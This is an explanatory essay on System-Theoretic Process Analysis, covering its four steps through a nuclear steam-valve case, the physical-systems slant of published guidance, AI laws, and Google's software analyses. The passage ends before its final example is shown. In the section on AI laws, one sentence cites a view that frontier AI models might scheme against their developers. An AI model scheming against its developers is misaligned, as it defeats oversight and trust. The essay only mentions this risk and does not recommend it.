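# STPA guidance for software and AI: what handbooks written for physical safety-critical systems leave out

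## What STPA is and how an analysis is carried out

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which engineers use to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. The standard introduction is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a free guide for practitioners. Analysts have applied STPA to aircraft, cars, radiotherapy machines and nuclear power plants. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) dates the nuclear work from roughly 2011. Most of the published guidance deals with physical systems like these, whose accidents happen at a particular place and time. Software services and AI systems can also cause harm without any such event, and people who work with STPA disagree about how well the existing guidance works for these systems.

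*An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens". The analyst has only a design to examine, without the wreckage an accident investigator would have, and so needs some prior idea of how accidents happen to know where to look. Leveson calls this idea an accident causality model and argues that every analyst has one, whether or not they are aware of it.

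### Accidents in which no part fails

The older methods are based on the assumption that accidents come from failing components. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail and notes what would follow. Other methods, such as fault tree analysis, link failures into chains. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a pressure tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts at operating pressure, and fragments injure someone. If accidents happen this way, the remedy is to break the chain at some point, with a tougher metal, a second tank wall or a barrier between the tank and the staff. The analyst can also estimate how often each link fails and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole chain.

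This works when the parts of a system behave the same way together as they do apart. Weight, for example, can be found by weighing the pieces and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumption was close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of earlier decades, but they object to relying on it for systems full of software. The calculation needs failures that occur at random with some known frequency, whereas software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs. *An STPA Primer* points out that software can also be perfectly reliable and still dangerous if its requirements call for dangerous behaviour.

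The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is an example of such an accident. According to Leveson and Thomas, the spacecraft used the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and descent engines to slow down, and its software had to shut the engines off as soon as the craft landed. Very sensitive sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown, and they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. These false signals were expected, but they were left out of the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point in the descent. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software interpreted the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

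It is hard to name the part that failed, because the sensors behaved normally for their type, the software met its written requirements, and the engines stopped when commanded to. A careful analyst using FMEA might have listed a false touchdown signal as a possible sensor fault. But a part-by-part method does not lead an analyst to ask the key question of whether a healthy sensor's normal behaviour becomes dangerous once someone starts a program early.

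### STAMP, the model behind the method

Leveson replaces the chain of failures with the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. In these terms, the lander's software did not adequately control the speed of descent, and an analyst can say this without deciding which component to blame.

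STAMP draws on systems theory, which holds that some properties belong only to a system as a whole. *An STPA Primer* gives the example of a nuclear plant. Nobody can tell whether the plant is safe by examining its valves, pipes and wires one at a time, because its safety depends on how they connect and interact. STAMP still includes component failures. Leveson describes the failure of the O-ring seal on the space shuttle Challenger as one way in which the system lost control of its propellant gas. "Control" is meant broadly and includes interlocks, backup equipment, maintenance procedures, government regulation, insurance and workplace culture.

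STAMP is a set of assumptions about accidents, and STPA is a four-step method for applying them in an analysis. Analysts move back and forth between the steps as they learn more, and they can begin while the design is still a rough sketch.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The analysis starts from what people want to avoid. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something involving a thing of value to stakeholders, where the outcome is unacceptable to them. The analyst lists the stakeholders (users, operators, customers and so on), asks what each of them values, and turns each answer into a loss. Deaths and damaged equipment qualify, and so do leaked data and a lost reputation, since the authors mean the method to cover any loss that stakeholders care to name. For a nuclear power plant their handbook lists four:

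- L1: people injured or killed
- L2: environment contaminated
- L3: equipment damage, counted as an economic loss
- L4: loss of electrical power generation

The analyst next identifies the hazards. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. This definition depends on where the system ends, so the analyst has to draw a system boundary. The handbook recommends drawing it around the parts the designers have some control over.

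The nuclear plant shows why, because whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone may depend on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have had no say over the town. So the release is the hazard, while the wind and the town are part of the environment, and the analyst assumes the worst about both. Under this definition, a release is still a hazard even if the wind carries it away from everyone.

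Leveson and Thomas add several rules based on mistakes they have seen beginners make. A hazard should describe the whole system, not a component, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. It should not contain the word "unsafe", which doesn't explain what makes the state unsafe. It has to be a state that the designers never want, which rules out "aircraft in flight". A list of more than about seven to ten hazards probably contains too much detail, and the analyst can break broad hazards into narrower ones later. Leveson and Thomas also give a fixed form for writing a hazard, which names the system, then the unsafe condition, then the numbers of the losses that could follow, in square brackets.

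A safety constraint is the condition the system must satisfy so that the hazard does not occur. It is written like the hazard, except that it states what must hold and its brackets refer back to the hazard. The analyst derives it by inverting the hazard's condition. In the aviation example, the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards, and the constraint is that aircraft must satisfy them. The nuclear hazard is "Nuclear power plant releases radioactive materials [L1, L2, L3, L4]", so an illustrative constraint is "Nuclear power plant must not release radioactive materials [H1]". A constraint can also specify what must happen if prevention fails. For the plant, an illustrative one would require operators to detect any release and limit people's exposure to it. Neither constraint mentions a filter, a valve or an alarm, because choosing a solution this early can lead the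 analyst to overlook better ones.

The handbook's other three hazards for the plant are a reactor temperature that is too high (H2), equipment operated beyond its limits (H3) and a reactor shutdown (H4). A shutdown is listed because it stops the plant from producing electricity (loss L4), even though shutting a reactor down is often the safe thing to do. An STPA analysis therefore includes conflicts between safety and output from the beginning, and one appears in step 3.

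### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, which Leveson and Thomas call a hierarchical control structure. It consists of feedback loops, in each of which a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) controls a process. Commands, which the method calls control actions, run down the page, and feedback runs up. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone will send the message or that the recipient will obey it.

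The analyst models each controller as having a control algorithm and a process model. The control algorithm is the rule for choosing commands, which is code in a machine and procedures or decision habits in a person. The process model is the controller's current representation of the thing it controls. The lander's software, for example, had a process model in which the craft was already on the ground. Many of the accidents that interest STPA's developers come from this kind of mismatch between the process model and reality.

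For these later steps, the handbook's tutorial switches from the nuclear plant to aircraft brakes. This section instead illustrates steps 2 to 4 with a fuller nuclear case from an earlier doctoral thesis by Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) starts from nearly the same losses and hazards and examines a single valve in a pressurised water reactor. In this type of plant, radioactive water from the reactor heats a separate, clean body of water inside a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. The main steam isolation valve sits on the pipe that carries the steam away, and it normally stays open. If a tube inside the steam generator ruptures, radioactive water gets into the clean side, and closing the valve confines it. Thomas counts any escape from the reactor's own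 cooling circuit as a release, whatever the quantity, so a ruptured tube with an open valve already amounts to hazard H1.

However, the steam also carries heat away from the reactor, so other cooling systems have to take over once the valve closes.

Four controllers in Thomas's diagram can command the valve to close: the human operator, an automatic protection system, a second automatic system that backs up the first, and a controller that relays manual commands. All four send their commands to a priority module, which decides which command reaches the valve. According to a 2014 summary of the case by VTT, a Finnish research centre, both automatic systems take priority over the operator. Feedback comes from a sensor that measures torque on the valve to detect whether it has closed, and from instruments that report pressures, the water level in the steam generator and the state of the backup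 cooling.

To decide well, a controller needs four facts in its process model: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the pipe feeding water to the generator is leaking, whether the steam pipe is leaking, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst next asks when each command in the diagram would be dangerous. An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types and hold that no others exist. The table shows each type for the command to close the steam valve, with the hazards Thomas assigned.

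| Type | Example for the command "close valve" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No command to close when a tube has ruptured or either pipe is leaking [H1, H2, H3] |
| The controller gives the command | Command to close when there is no rupture or leak [H4]; command to close during a rupture or leak when the other cooling systems are inadequate [H1, H2, H3] |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Command to close while pressure in the steam generator is still high [H2, H3]; command to close too long after a tube rupture [H1, H2, H3] |
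| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because closing the valve is a single order with no duration |

For the last type the handbook's aircraft example is clearer: automatic brakes that release before the plane has slowed to taxiing speed.

Each entry must say in what context the command is dangerous, because a command that was dangerous in every context would have no place in the design. The context must describe the true state of the system. "The operator does not close the valve when a tube has ruptured" is a proper entry, but "when the operator wrongly thinks the tubes are intact" gives a cause, and the analyst identifies causes in step 4. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the worst case includes a safeguard that does not work.

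Thomas searched for contexts systematically by listing all sixteen combinations of four facts with two possible values each. For each combination, he asked whether closing the valve would be hazardous and whether leaving it open would be. Both were hazardous in the seven combinations where something has ruptured or leaked and the other cooling systems are inadequate. In those cases, closing the valve deprives the reactor of cooling, while leaving it open lets radioactive water spread or the steam generator run dry. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven cases for this valve. The working answer was to leave the valve open if the only damage was a ruptured tube, and to close it in the other six cases. Existing valve controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve on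 any rupture. Thomas did not offer this answer as a finished design rule and asked for specialists to review it. Still, the analysis raised a question about a real type of plant that existing designs did not address, without assuming that the valve or its controllers were broken.

Analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on a controller, again by inverting it. In VTT's summary, the command to close the valve during a tube rupture with inadequate backup cooling becomes a rule that the valve must stay open in that situation.

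### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe the causal factors that lead to an unsafe control action or to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas want the analyst to look for scenarios that explain why a controller would give an unsafe command (or withhold a necessary one) and scenarios that explain how a correct command could fail to have its effect.

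In STPA, analysts consider four possible causes when a controller acts unsafely. The controller may have broken down, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. The process model may be wrong because feedback was false, late or missing, because the controller misread or ignored the feedback, or because the designers never provided any.

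VTT's list of reasons why an operator might leave the steam valve open after a tube rupture goes well beyond broken equipment. A simultaneous fault in the water supply could keep the level in the steam generator almost steady and so hide the rupture. The operator's screen could have frozen. The operator might notice the problem and wait for the automatic protection system to deal with it, or might hesitate because an unnecessary shutdown costs money and managers discourage it.

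Items like these are raw material. Leveson and Thomas warn that a bare list of single causes takes the analyst back to something like FMEA, because accidents often need several factors together. They ask for a connected account, which for the plant might read as follows (the wording is an illustration, assembled from VTT's items):

> A steam generator tube ruptures while the other cooling systems are adequate. At the same time, a fault in the water supply keeps the water level nearly constant, so the operator believes the tubes are intact and does not order the valve closed. Radioactive water passes into the clean side of the plant [H1].

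In an example of the other kind of scenario, the operator gives the order in time, but the mechanism that moves the valve has lost power and the valve stays open.

Engineers can act on either account. For the masked rupture, they could give the operator a sign of rupture that does not depend on water level, such as a reading of radioactivity in the steam pipe, and then test whether operators respond to it. The links in square brackets let a reviewer trace a recommendation back through the scenario, the unsafe control action and the hazard to the loss that justifies it. STPA does not give the analyst a probability. *An STPA Primer* defends this omission by arguing that, for a complex system, anyone who calculates a probability has to leave out important causes that have no known frequency.

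### Diffuse harm

Diffuse harm is spread over many people or a long time, with no single accident, and is often disputed and hard to trace to one cause. In Step 1, the analyst names a loss and a state of the system that leads to it, such as contamination and the release of radioactive material that leads to it. With diffuse harm, people may dispute both the loss and the link. In Steps 3 and 4, the analyst looks for a command that is dangerous in its context, but diffuse harm may build up from millions of commands that each look harmless.

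## Why the published guidance concentrates on physical systems

An analyst who wants to apply STPA to diffuse harm will find very few worked examples to follow. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) says that many current guidelines focus on traditional safety-critical systems "such as nuclear power plants", and that only a handful of published analyses deal with AI and the harms of algorithms. It uses "safety-critical" for systems that can kill people, damage property or harm the environment.

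The three researchers, who also wrote PHASE, an adaptation of STPA for AI, make this claim in their introduction without giving counts. A count of the published examples mostly supports it. Nearly all of the guidance concerns physical systems, though only a small share covers nuclear power, less than covers aviation or cars.

### The primer and the handbook

Leveson wrote the *STPA Primer* in 2013 because people kept asking for a tutorial. Until then they had to learn the method from her book *Engineering a Safer World* and from academic papers, which had no room for a tutorial. Leveson and Thomas's handbook followed in 2018. Its appendices are easy to sort by subject and contain five lists of losses and hazards, eight control structures and four tables of unsafe control actions.

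| Domain | Hazard lists | Control structures | Tables of unsafe control actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, civil and military | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cars | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Medicine | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Missile defence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 |

The only nuclear item is the short list of losses and hazards from the previous section. No example deals with an online service, a database or a machine-learning system.

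The tutorial chapter has the same slant. Its running example comes from aerospace, and of its eight sample hazards, four concern aircraft and the others a satellite, a drone, an unspecified vehicle and a nuclear plant. Leveson and Thomas also give eight sample losses, including the loss of sensitive information. Brackets after the sample hazards list the losses they can lead to, and the loss of sensitive information is the only one of the eight that never appears there, so a reader concerned about leaked data sees no example of a hazard that leads to it.

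These examples do include software, since two of the four tables of unsafe control actions have a computer as the controller. One covers the automatic brakes of an aircraft. The other covers Auto-Hold, a feature that keeps a stopped car still after the driver releases the brake pedal. One entry in that table describes the software holding the brakes while the driver presses the accelerator. The handbook therefore offers a good deal to someone whose software moves machinery, but much less to someone whose software produces a search result, a credit decision or a picture.

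Two examples come closer to the missing kind of harm. The first is in the opening chapter, where Leveson and Thomas use six incidents to show why older methods fall short. Five involve aircraft or spacecraft, and the sixth involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the ferries set off the devices, the cars could not be driven ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The incident disrupted a transport service but killed no one and destroyed no vehicles. Even so, it happened on one day in one place, and nobody had to argue about whether it had happened.

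The other example is a control structure for the approval of medicines in the United States. A bad drug harms patients across the country, and doctors may take years to notice, so this is the closest example in the appendices to diffuse harm. But the appendices include only the diagram, without a list of hazards or a table of unsafe control actions.

### Standards and sector guides

Standards bodies have also taken up the method. *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes*, a one-page list from MIT, where Leveson works, has twelve entries, grouped here by sector.

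| Sector | Documents |
|---|---|
| Aviation | ASTM WK60748, SAE AIR6913, RTCA DO-356A |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 21448, SAE J3187 |
| Nuclear power | EPRI 3002016698 and 3002018387 (one entry), NEI 20-07 Rev D |
| Cyber security | NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2, IET code of practice |
| Defence | IEC 63187 |
| Medical devices | UL 2800-1 |
| Any industry | SAE J3187A |

Both nuclear entries are about digital controls. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, covers STPA for digital instrumentation and control. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, outlines the steps of STPA in draft guidance on common cause failure, in which one flaw, such as the same programming error in every backup channel, disables several safeguards at once. Both documents address software as a possible cause of a nuclear accident.

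The two cyber security entries fit the physical pattern least well. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests building attack scenarios from the loss scenarios of an STPA analysis, and the loss could be stolen data. The other, a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, covers security and safety together.

SAE, an engineering society that sets standards for vehicles and aircraft, has extended its STPA guidance beyond cars but still restricts it to safety-critical systems. According to MIT, its recommended practice J3187 is for "Automotive Safety Critical Systems", while the revised version, J3187A, is for "Safety-Critical Evaluations in Any Industry". In March 2025 SAE published a further standard, J3307, for safety-critical systems in all industries. Someone analysing a hiring tool may reasonably wonder whether these documents are meant for them.

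Guides for particular audiences also focus on machines. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, presents STPA to aviation safety managers as a way to examine an entire system, whereas other methods concentrate on the risks of individual tasks. Berger (2024), at VTT, drew on the literature and personal experience to write a guide that complements the handbook. It adds optional extensions for security and human-machine interaction, and a scoring method for identifying the most critical results. Its running example is an autonomous work machine.

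### What researchers have analysed

Handbooks can lag behind practice, but surveys of the literature show what people have analysed. The largest survey, *The past and present of System-Theoretic Accident Model And Processes (STAMP)* (Patriarca, Chatzimichailidou and colleagues, 2022), examined 321 documents on STAMP, STPA and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a companion method for investigating accidents. It found applications across various industries and stages of a system's life. *Systems theoretic accident model and process (STAMP)* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 121 documents and likewise concluded that people have applied the model in most industries. About 64% of those documents were applications, about 22% extended the methods and about 7% compared them with others.

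A smaller review, *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models*, compares three approaches to accident analysis and tabulates 16 studies that used STAMP or its methods. Five are maritime, two concern mines, and two concern oil, gas or pipelines. Rail, aviation, the military, public health, indoor environments and software-controlled systems have one each. One study of human factors belongs to no clear sector, and none of the 16 is nuclear. Sixteen studies are too few to rank industries, and four of the five maritime ones come from Finland, so shipping's lead may reflect the interests of a few research groups.

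The best evidence on AI comes from Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, who surveyed 31 papers that combine STPA or STAMP with machine learning or autonomous systems. Sorted by the object under study, their table gives:

- 11 papers on autonomous road vehicles
- 6 on robots that work alongside people or in groups
- 5 on autonomous ships
- 5 on other machines (a drone, an underwater vehicle, a crane, a robotic flight simulator and an aeronautical system)
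- 1 on a smart television
- 1 on electronic health services
- 2 with no particular object

All 31 papers address safety, and 23 address nothing else. Five add security, one adds reliability, and the television and e-health papers add privacy. One paper from 2023 uses ChatGPT to help the analyst, but the system under analysis is a vehicle.

This result partly reflects how Qi and colleagues searched. They were interested in learning components inside physical machines, and they searched titles and abstracts for "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" as well as for machine learning, so they would naturally find papers on cars and robots. Their search also ended in early 2023, before most of the work on generative models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which came too late to be included, applies the method to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Still, even with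 "machine learning" as a search term, they found no paper on a recommendation system, a credit model or a benefits algorithm, all of which were in wide use by then.

Nuclear power is one sector among several, supplying one of the handbook's 17 examples and two of MIT's twelve entries. It is absent from both of the research samples that can be counted. Aviation is arguably the most prominent sector in the guidance, and road vehicles are the most prominent in the work on machine learning. Rismani and colleagues named nuclear plants only as an example, so these counts correct their choice of example more than their argument.

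### Accidents, sponsors and habit

The published guidance concentrates on physical systems partly because of the background of the people who developed the method. Leveson and Thomas trace the first engineering uses of systems theory to the missile and early warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes her 40 years in safety engineering and mentions helping to write the accident reports on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the space shuttle Columbia and the Texas City refinery. She took up workplace safety only in the few years before 2020, after people suggested that her engineering approaches might help there. The method seems to have reached new fields when someone in those fields asked for it.

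The handbook's examples also come from work for particular clients and partners. Leveson and Thomas say that the hazard lists were used in real projects and that the control structures come from their own projects. Their acknowledgements give an idea of who was interested. Of the 22 people they thank by name, four worked at Ford, three at the US Air Force, and two each at the aircraft maker Embraer and the engineering contractor Fluor. Boeing, General Motors and FedEx had one each.

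But Akamai, which delivers web content, employed three of the 22, as many as the Air Force did. The appendices contain nothing resembling Akamai's business, so a software company's interest was evidently not enough to produce a published example. The handbook gives no reason, but companies may be reluctant to publish analyses of their own services.

Aviation authorities have put money and staff time into STPA. The UK Civil Aviation Authority paid for *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which uses electric air taxis as its case study. Experts from ICAO, NASA and the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities tried STPA on real systems and compared it with their current approaches and with recent accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX. No comparable group of regulators appears to have done this for software services or AI.

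Sponsorship explains the handbook and the standards better than it explains the research. Patriarca and colleagues found no visible industry engagement in most of the publications they reviewed, and many academics were therefore free to choose other subjects. The survey by Qi and colleagues, for example, was supported by European and British public research funds, but the team still demonstrated their own extension of STPA on automatic emergency braking. They chose it partly because another group had already published an STPA analysis of such a system, which gave them a baseline for comparison.

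Published examples therefore tend to produce more examples of the same kind. Leveson and Thomas encourage this, noting that hazards within an industry are often very similar and that an analyst can probably reuse an existing list with small changes. An engineer at a car company can start with four ready-made hazards, such as a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects, while an engineer at a social media company has no such list.

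### Regulators and accident reports

In several of these industries, companies have to analyse hazards. A manufacturer cannot certify a new airliner without a safety assessment, and the SAE document AIR6913 explains how to use STPA "during Development and Safety Assessment of Civil Aircraft". The method fits into a task that already has a budget and a deadline, and whose results the regulator will read. NEI's draft does something similar for nuclear plants, where a utility must satisfy the regulator that a single flaw will not defeat its safety systems.

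None of this requires the use of STPA. By MIT's description, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's code of practice "recommends" the method, the medical device standard "mentions" it, and NEI "outlines" it. Regulators created the demand for hazard analysis, and STPA is an alternative to fault trees and FMEA for meeting it.

Shipping accounts for five of the 16 STAMP studies in *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models* and five of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, yet MIT's list contains no maritime standard. Nuclear power has two entries on the list but no studies in either sample. This suggests that official guidance depends more on the needs of regulated companies than on the volume of research. The inference is weak because the numbers are small and the list covers only documents that its compilers knew about.

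These industries also have many accident reports. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) reviewed 73 articles, published between 1990 and mid-2018, that used one of four methods to study accidents. The most common settings were aviation, shipping, rail, public health and mining, which suggests that researchers can find accidents there that are documented well enough to study. Only six of the articles used STAMP or CAST, so the review is poor evidence of how popular STPA itself is.

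Developers of a method can use a documented accident to test it. They can give analysts the design of a system without mentioning the accident it later had, then see whether the analysis finds the cause. Leveson and Thomas report that some comparisons between STPA and older methods worked this way, and that only STPA found the cause. Such a test can also use incidents without physical damage. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot study on a software service that Google's engineers could judge against major incidents the company had already had. But the test needs a distinct event with a known cause, which diffuse harm seldom provides.

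### Agreement on what counts as an accident

Another reason, according to Rismani and colleagues, is that people have traditionally applied STPA where there is consensus on what is unsafe, as with an aircraft that could crash. They call the harms of AI "diverse, contested, and often context-dependent", with no single agreed idea of an acceptable outcome. They also cite a review by Shelby and colleagues that collected at least 170 articles on the social harms of algorithmic systems, which gives some idea of how many losses an analyst might list.

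The handbook's examples depend on this consensus. In the radiation therapy list, the main hazard is a wrong dose, which Leveson and Thomas divide into cases such as the right dose to the right patient in the wrong location. Each case makes sense because the treatment can be compared with a prescription. In the table for aircraft brakes, one unsafe control action is a brake command that comes more than "TBD seconds" (to be determined) after touchdown. Leveson and Thomas can leave the number blank because they expect engineers to work it out later from the runway and the aircraft's speed and weight. It is hard to see who would set a similar limit on how much misleading content a recommendation system may show.

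STPA does not create this agreement. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses, and that the people modelling a system must agree on its purpose. In their example, a traveller would say an airport exists to carry passengers, the local government would say it exists to raise revenue, and a shopkeeper would say it exists to bring in customers. In aviation, though, a regulator has settled the most important losses long before the analysis starts, and everyone at the airport wants to avoid a crash.

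Consensus about accidents and hazards is probably the most basic of these causes, because the others partly depend on it. A government can order an investigation into every crash only if people can tell when a crash has happened, and a regulator can demand a hazard analysis only if people share some idea of the hazards. However, the support for this cause is weaker because it rests on argument, whereas sponsors and standards can be counted. Consensus is also incomplete in the traditional industries. For example, a neighbour of a nuclear plant might well welcome the reactor shutdown that the handbook lists as a hazard.

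### What laws on AI require

AI developers now have legal duties too, but these do not serve the same role as certification does for aircraft. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them, but the article does not specify a method of hazard analysis.

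A provider could use STPA for this. As Rismani and colleagues point out, the Act distinguishes an AI system from the AI model inside it, which suits STPA because it is a method for whole systems. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an STPA analysis contains no probabilities, so the provider would have to get them elsewhere. The Act does mention a technique for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Such testing examines a finished component, whereas hazard analysis can begin with a sketch of the whole system.

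California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework. Neither law specifies a hazard analysis method, so developers can largely choose their own, and they may not choose a demanding one. Greenblatt, whom *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Greenblatt's reasons are the difficulty of securing the systems and of dealing with models that might scheme against their developers.

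The AI Act and SB 53 don't name STPA, but this omission shouldn't be given too much weight. The documents that mention STPA for aircraft and cars are mostly industry standards, which fill in the details of the law. The AI Act also relies on technical standards, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards. A standard for STPA could therefore become part of AI regulation.

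SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a more serious limit. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage. A developer can therefore meet the law's requirements on catastrophic risk without examining harm that builds up over millions of ordinary uses.

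## The view that STPA already covers software and only examples are missing

Some people who use STPA think the shortage of software cases is a gap in the teaching material, not a flaw in the method. On this view, an engineer at a social media company needs the same four steps as an engineer at a car company, and lacks only worked examples from a familiar kind of system. Leveson and Thomas supply the general argument. The practical evidence comes mostly from engineers at Google, who use STPA on what they call "pure software systems", as opposed to software that runs a machine. Neither group explicitly says that only examples are missing, but their claims and experience are the best support for the view.

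### A method for any loss

Leveson and Thomas class safety, security, maintainability and operability as emergent properties, meaning properties of a system as a whole. STAMP applies to all emergent properties, so Leveson, who wrote the handbook's opening chapter, concludes that STPA "can be used for any system property, including cybersecurity".

In the tutorial chapter, Thomas applies this to the individual steps. In step 1, the analyst decides whether the analysis is about deaths, privacy, performance or something else, since a loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable. According to Thomas, steps 2 and 3 stay the same whichever property is chosen. This is plausible, because a control structure records who commands whom, and the four types of unsafe control action are ways any command can go wrong. Thomas does not say this about step 4, although the usual causes, such as missing feedback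 or a wrong process model, are not limited to machinery either.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that most software-related losses today come from requirements errors, because somebody wrongly assumed how the system would operate or did not provide for some condition. If that is right, software engineers need a way to find missing requirements, and it should make little difference whether the software moves a valve or changes a database record. However, Leveson's examples are mainly refineries, chemical plants and an oil well.

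The handbook contains one long example that goes beyond physical safety. In chapter 5, Leveson and Thomas analyse the effectiveness of systems engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a design and coordinating the specialists who build it. They imagine a company with problems they say are common in industry. The analyst interviews managers, engineers and, if possible, customers, and learns that contract negotiations produce unrealistic budgets and that project managers skip the reviews meant to catch problems early. From these interviews, the analyst works out what culture the company needs and then writes requirements, one of which is that someone other than the project manager must decide whether a project has passed a review.

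Next the analyst draws the company as a control structure, with executives and managers as controllers, and looks for where each requirement is met. In the handbook's diagram, four controllers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects among themselves, but nobody is responsible for this coordination. Tracing the requirements reveals other weaknesses, such as greater rewards for meeting a schedule than for quality or safety.

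As with diffuse harm, the damage in this case builds up through years of ordinary decisions, without an accident to investigate. But the case is an illustration, and most of it consists of matching requirements to responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas suggest a full causal analysis only for some parts, for example where nobody knows why risk management has been inadequate. The people involved also share an employer, who can settle disputes about the company's goals.

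Others have worked on getting from STPA to finished code. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) combines the method with software verification and testing. Engineers identify software-related hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and show that the design and code meet those requirements. Albertella, of the consultancy Codethink, describes using STPA results to engineer systems such as automated driving, where a single application may contain many millions of lines of code. This work shows that STPA can guide programmers, but the software is still part of a safety-critical machine.

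### Google's pilot and the quota rightsizer

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, took up STPA. They normally manage outages with an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have before its developers must stop releasing changes. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) argues that this is no longer enough, because some losses, such as privacy breaches, data loss and failures of regulatory compliance, need an error budget of zero.

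Google first used STPA in 2020 and published details of a pilot study in 2021. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a Google service, and the same analysis done at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a second-hand account, and Google's 2024 article and 2025 workshop slides do not repeat the figures. The claim about prevented incidents is also hypothetical. Engineers who find a defect on paper still have to persuade someone to fix it, and people who already know about an incident may find its causes more easily.

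Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain the method through a 2021 outage. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. The USENIX article has no formal list of losses, but the loss here is a major outage. In the control loop, the rightsizer is the controller and the quota system is the controlled process. The rightsizer sends commands to reduce quotas and receives figures on current usage as feedback. A command is unsafe when it lowers a quota below what the service needs, because the service then runs short of resources. The corresponding constraint is that the rightsizer must never lower a quota below that level.

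The analysts then asked how the rightsizer could break that rule. It might make a bad decision, it might receive wrong feedback or none, its command might not arrive, or the quota system might mishandle the command. Wrong feedback stood out. The usage figure came from several data collectors and complicated arithmetic. If the result was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and cut the quota to match. Google's engineers had paid close attention to the algorithm that adjusts quotas and much less to the figures it relied on.

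In the 2021 incident, the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused the outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* and gives the delay as 30 days.

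Falzone and Treynor Sloss say little about the repair beyond noting that the feedback paths offered many opportunities for improvement and that the solutions involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer. They do not say whether the analysis came before or after the outage, so the case is better evidence that STPA can explain such a flaw than that it can predict one. They report that analyses of other complex Google systems found hundreds of scenarios before any outage, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks, but they do not list the scenarios.

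### A road closure missing from the map

A later case from Google Maps gives more detail, and here the analysis clearly came first. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe a system that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto the map. Colleagues had approved the design, but nobody had built it yet. The analysis began with these entries, slightly reworded here:

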